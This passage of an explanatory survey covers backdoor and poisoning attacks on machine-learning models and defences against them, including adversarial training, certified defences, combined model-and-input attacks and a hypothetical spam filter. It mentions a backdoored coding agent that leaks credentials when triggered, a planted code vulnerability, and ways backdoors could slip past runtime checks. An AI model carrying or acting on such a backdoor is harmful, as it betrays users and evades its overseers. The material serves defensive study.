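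*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors through the internal mechanisms they share with a dummy backdoor. It tested triggers based on fixed words, grammar, and Biblical or Shakespearean style, but each result came from a single run. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that complete removal remains unsolved, because repairs can reduce the threat but a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

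### Checking inputs while the model is in use

A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can block inputs that contain it while working on a repair. Wang and colleagues built a filter that measured how strongly each input activated the units associated with the backdoor. When set to reject 5 per cent of clean pictures, the filter missed less than 1.63 per cent of triggered ones in the four poisoned models. It missed 4.3 and 28.5 per cent in the other two, again because their reconstructed triggers were a poor match. Rejecting one clean picture in 20 would also be too much for most services.

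Other checks don't require a known trigger. A system could faintly overlay several different photographs on an image of a road sign and classify each result. The answers for a normal sign should vary, while a strong trigger may keep forcing the same one. This check would miss a trigger that stops working when the picture changes. For text, Huster and colleagues describe methods that make small changes to the input. They also describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, which has a language model write out its reasoning and looks for conflicts between that reasoning and the final answer. It would miss a backdoor that also produces plausible reasoning.

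The signs that Microsoft's scanner uses could also help here, since a sudden drop in entropy may mean a trigger is present. But a question with only one sensible answer also produces predictable output, so entropy alone would cause many false alarms.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Because all these methods can fail, a company can design the rest of the system as if the model had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on a model's origin with runtime filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Microsoft likewise describes its scanner as one part of a broader defence.

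The most useful measure for an agent is to restrict what it can reach. If a company ran Zhan's backdoored programming agent on an isolated machine with no real credentials and allowed connections only to approved addresses, the trigger would still work, but the agent could not send real credentials to the attacker. Software outside the model has to enforce these restrictions, because a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in the prompt.

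Isolating the agent does not protect a company that later uses insecure code the agent wrote. That code needs the same review as code from an unknown contractor. Automated scanners can catch familiar flaws, but Anthropic's example of a planted vulnerability was subtle enough that a reviewer would have needed to know about that type of attack to spot it.

A backdoored classifier does harm directly through its wrong answers. A car maker could run a second road-sign classifier from an unrelated supplier and have the car slow down when the two disagree. A sticker that triggers a backdoor in one classifier is unlikely to fool the other, unless the suppliers started from the same base model or trained on the same poisoned data. However, if each classifier is 96.5 per cent accurate, they could disagree on as many as 7 per cent of ordinary signs, and the car would need to handle each of those cases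 safely.

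## Whether a defence against one attack helps against the other

In experiments, adversarial training has stopped some kinds of poisoning but made some backdoors stronger. It might be expected to help because poisoning and adversarial examples can both exploit the same non-robust features in images. Developers sometimes call a model robust without naming the attack it resists, so a model described this way may still be vulnerable to the other attack.

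### Poison that adversarial training stops

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied availability attacks like Fowl's, in which the attacker slightly changes the training pictures and leaves the labels correct. They proved that adversarial training can limit the damage. If the attacker moves each picture by at most e, the clean original lies within e of the poisoned version. Adversarial training with a budget of e minimises the worst loss anywhere within that distance, which includes the loss on the original. Therefore:

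average loss on clean pictures ≤ average worst-case loss around poisoned pictures

For example, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 might raise a pixel's value from 0.50 to 0.53. Adversarial training with the same budget covers every value from 0.50 to 0.56, including the original 0.50. The guarantee is useful only if training makes the worst-case loss small, and it does not hold if the developer's budget is smaller than the attacker's.

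Tao and colleagues tested six such attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Training method | No poison | Worst of six attacks | Mildest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.62% | 9.40% | 61.35% |
| With random noise | 94.26% | 10.52% | 63.36% |
| Adversarial | 85.18% | 82.84% | 86.74% |

One of the attacks added the same random pattern to every picture in a class. It took about six seconds to prepare, compared with five days for an earlier method, and models trained on the pictures in the ordinary way were about as accurate as guessing. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 84.57 per cent. But if the data were never poisoned, adversarial training needlessly lowers accuracy by more than nine percentage points.

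In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) studied targeted poisoning. They poisoned 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set with an improved version of feature collision and retrained only the final layer of the network.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
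| Training on simulated poison | 10% | 88.64% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.34% |

Ordinary adversarial training worked against poisoning, but it reduced accuracy by 14 points. The team's variant, which trains on simulated poison, reduced it by about three. In each batch, the developer picks some pictures as pretend targets and gives them wrong labels. The developer then perturbs the other pictures so that training on them would push the model towards those wrong labels, and trains on the whole batch with the correct labels. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is one trial.

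The two filters did best here, but the researchers had given them the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know. When the researchers trained a whole network from scratch and tested it against the gradient alignment attack, their variant protected it much better than filters did. The attack's success rate fell from 90 per cent to zero, even though the attacker had adapted to the defence.

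Stickers were harder to defend against. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels on 5 per cent of the training pictures created a backdoor that worked 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The best version of the defence, which pasted pieces of other pictures into each training picture, reduced the success rate to about 26 per cent. Pasting in random noise reduced it to 30 per cent for a noise-like trigger, but only to 66 per cent for a small logo.

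### Backdoors that adversarial training strengthens

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a backdoor much easier to install. They added a small sticker to pictures from one class, amounting to 5 per cent of the training set, and left the labels correct. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same data. Robust accuracy in the table is the adversarially trained network's accuracy on adversarial examples. The normally trained network's accuracy on such examples was 0.1 per cent or less.

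| Pictures | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

A training method designed for formal verification had the same side effect, raising the backdoor's success on digits from 36.3 to 92.4 per cent. Adversarial training also let the attacker use less poison. With 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, the backdoor worked 15.2 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 88.9 per cent after adversarial training.

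Weng and colleagues explain why adversarial training strengthens backdoors by looking at the features each network uses. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, but a sticker used as a backdoor trigger survives small perturbations. If the sticker turns a pixel from black to white, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can undo only about 3 per cent of the change, so the sticker remains a reliable sign of the class. This explanation may be incomplete, because adversarial training also strengthened a backdoor whose trigger removed the blue from a small area, and the researchers regard that trigger as a non-robust feature.

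The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description. The reviewer suggested a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and so more readily learn triggers that always appear with the correct class.

Adversarial training may also affect other defences. In adversarially trained networks, spectral signatures and activation clustering did no better than chance at finding the poison in CIFAR-10. About half the pictures they removed were poisoned, the same share as in the target class as a whole. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, seemed to work better with adversarial training. It cut the success rate of a complex watermark trigger from 92.7 to 1.2 per cent in the adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7 to 39.3 per cent in the ordinary one. However, the ordinary networks in these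 comparisons were trained on mislabelled poison and the adversarially trained ones on correctly labelled poison, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from adversarial training.

### Matching the training to the trigger

These findings are easier to reconcile if the outcome depends on whether the perturbations used in training can destroy the trigger. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested this by varying both the perturbations and the trigger. One kind of adversarial training changed colour values slightly, as Weng's had. Another, spatial adversarial training, distorted the picture by moving pixels slightly.

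When a sticker of 3 by 3 pixels triggered the backdoor on CIFAR-10, training on colour changes at first reproduced Weng's result. The backdoor grew stronger as the perturbation budget rose, and at 12/255 it worked every time. At 16/255 it almost disappeared, but accuracy on clean pictures had fallen to about 70 per cent. Spatial training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 3.03 per cent and kept accuracy at 84.21 per cent, probably because bending the picture distorts the sticker. Random bending that lowered accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 44.98 per cent.

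The results were reversed when the backdoor's trigger was a faint cartoon image blended into the whole picture. Training on colour changes of only 4/255 cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.47 to 4.56 per cent, while spatial training did not work well.

A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, and accuracy fell from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, and one trigger still worked 22.88 per cent of the time.

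*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still summarises this research as showing that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make models more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao's experiments support the more specific conclusion that adversarial training with small colour changes helps against faint poison, which is what Tao studied, but can make a high-contrast sticker more influential unless the perturbation budget is very large. Adversarial training doesn't help much against false labels, because it treats the labels as correct and teaches the model to apply them to nearby inputs as well.

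### A guarantee against both

A certified defence against one attack may give no guarantee against the other. Randomised smoothing certifies predictions against small changes to one input, but it takes the trained model as given, including any backdoor. Partition aggregation certifies predictions against changed training examples, but its guarantee does not cover changes to the input, such as an added sticker.

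Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, combined the two ideas in one certificate, which covers an attacker who changes both the training data and the input:

1. Draw a small random sample, or bag, from the training set.
2. Change some of the values in the sampled examples at random, then train a model on them.
3. Add the same kind of noise to the new input and classify it.
4. Repeat this with about 1,000 models and return the most common label.

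Sampling leaves most of the models with little or no poisoned data. If 300 of 60,000 training pictures are poisoned and each bag holds 100, the chance that a bag contains no poison is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

The noise limits how much the remaining poison and the trigger can affect the prediction. Suppose every pixel is black or white, and the noise flips each one with probability 0.2. If an attacker turns a black pixel white, the pixel is white after the noise with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2. One change can therefore make any outcome at most four times as likely. BagFlip computes the worst case over all possible bags and checks whether the winning label would still have more than half the votes.

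The table shows results for two-class tasks. "Certified" means the share of test pictures with a correct answer that provably would not change, even if the attacker altered one value in the test picture and one in each poisoned training picture. In the second row, the attacker could change a training label instead.

| Task | Accuracy | Certified, no training data poisoned | Certified, some training data poisoned |
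|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 1 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 91.9% with 3% poisoned |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 97% | 81% | 60% with 0.5% poisoned |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 71.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% with 0.2% poisoned |

Zhang and colleagues report that they could certify against almost no backdoor poisoning on the full CIFAR-10 set or on EMBER, a malware dataset. The figures in the table are also for an attacker who can change only one value per picture, whereas the sticker in Gao's experiments covered nine pixels. A joint guarantee is possible, but so far it covers easy tasks and triggers much smaller than those researchers normally use.

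The extra noise also usually weakened bagging's guarantees when the attacker could alter poisoned digits in any way but could not alter the test input.

### An attacker who does both

In the toy classifier, an attacker who can move both the boundary and the point at 6 could move the boundary to 5.5 and the point to 5.4. The attacker then changes the input less than with evasion alone, and the classifier mislabels fewer other points than with poisoning alone.

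Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied attacks on neural networks that combine a poisoned model with an adversarial input. Their attacker supplies a model altered to misclassify a particular input, then submits a slightly perturbed version of that input. The method alternates between adjusting the input and adjusting the model, holding the other fixed each time.

Combining the attacks helps far more in a network than in the toy classifier. The attacker only has to make the boundary bulge out around one point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a bulge's volume shrinks much faster than its height, so moving the input slightly towards the boundary means the bulge affects many fewer other inputs. In a test on a skin-lesion classifier, Pang and colleagues limited the change to the input and the side effects on other inputs to 0.2 each, on scales from 0 to 1.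 The classifier's confidence in the attacker's chosen diagnosis was about 0.25 when only the input was changed, about 0.4 when only the model was changed, and more than 0.8 when both were changed.

Splitting the attack between the model and the input can also help it evade tests that check only one of them. On a 20-class version of ImageNet, altering the model less and the input more reduced the detection rate of a test for altered models from 63 to 44 per cent, but raised that of one test for altered inputs from 17 to 53 per cent. The attacker therefore has to balance the two. On CIFAR-10, one such balance kept the detection rates of all three tests between 29 and 43 per cent.

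After Pang's team tried to repair the skin-lesion model with adversarial training, ordinary adversarial examples succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time, even with changes of up to 0.03. The combined attack still succeeded almost 80 per cent of the time with changes of no more than 0.001. A developer who tested the repaired model only with ordinary adversarial examples would have seen a clear improvement and missed the remaining weakness. The combined attack requires control of the model before the victim receives it, so the result applies to a malicious supplier rather than an ordinary spammer.

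### A spam filter that retrains every week

Suppose an email provider builds its spam filter on a downloaded language model and fine-tunes it every week on user reports. The filter can face both attacks at once. One attacker rewords spam until it gets through. Another uses many accounts to mark spam as legitimate. A third supplied the base model and trained it to treat any message with a secret phrase as legitimate.

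The false reports are a label-flipping attack, since the messages don't change. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which well-chosen label flips poisoned even learners trained to be robust. Label flips can also install a backdoor, as *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) showed on CIFAR-10, although the strongest of the three data filters it tested stopped the attack.

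The next table contains judgements about this imaginary filter, not measurements. "Helps" means that the defence would make the usual form of the attack much harder, though it might not stop every attacker.

| Defence | Evasion by rewording | Data poisoning by false reports | Backdoored base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Does not help: the filter makes the same mistakes however well the provider documents its data | Helps: the provider can ignore reports from new or linked accounts, though not from hijacked genuine ones | Partly helps: a signature exposes a swapped file but not a dishonest supplier |
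| Sanitisation | Does not help: removing bad training examples doesn't stop new wordings | Partly helps: contradictory reports stand out, but coordinated ones can look normal | Does not help: the backdoor came from data the provider never had |
| Adversarial training | Partly helps: the filter learns to resist the kinds of rewording used in training | Does not help: the filter learns the false label for reworded versions too | Does not help: the training messages are unlikely to contain the secret phrase |
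| Model scanning | Does not help: a model without a backdoor can still be fooled | Partly helps: a scan may find a planted trigger, but not a general shift in what counts as spam | Partly helps: scanners find some fixed phrases but may miss triggers defined by meaning |
| Input filtering | Helps: replacing look-alike characters and reading text inside images undoes common tricks | Partly helps: blocked messages never reach the training set, but false reports on other messages do | Partly helps: the provider can block the phrase once it knows it |
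| Limits on outputs | Partly helps: disabling links in mail from strangers makes missed spam less harmful | Partly helps: users can recover wrongly blocked mail if the filter quarantines it instead of deleting it | Partly helps: disabled links limit the harm whatever caused the mistake |

Some defences against one attack weaken protection against the other. User reports are the provider's main way of correcting evasion, because spam that gets through can become a training example within days, but they also let an attacker poison the training data. If 40 genuine users report a message as spam and 60 of the attacker's accounts mark it as legitimate, a simple majority gives it the wrong label. If the provider counts only accounts more than a year old, and these include 30 of the genuine users but only five of the attacker's accounts, the message gets the right label by 30 votes to five. Ignoring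 all reports would block the poisoner completely, but the filter would stop learning about new wordings.

The provider can also keep a set of emails that its own staff have labelled, test each week's filter on them, and return to the previous version if accuracy drops. This works against false reports that do broad damage. It doesn't remove the backdoor in the base model, because every earlier version of the filter has the same one.

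If the provider later adds adversarial training, it should repeat its backdoor tests as well as its evasion tests. Weng's results came from images and may not carry over to email, but they are a good reason not to assume the old test results still apply.
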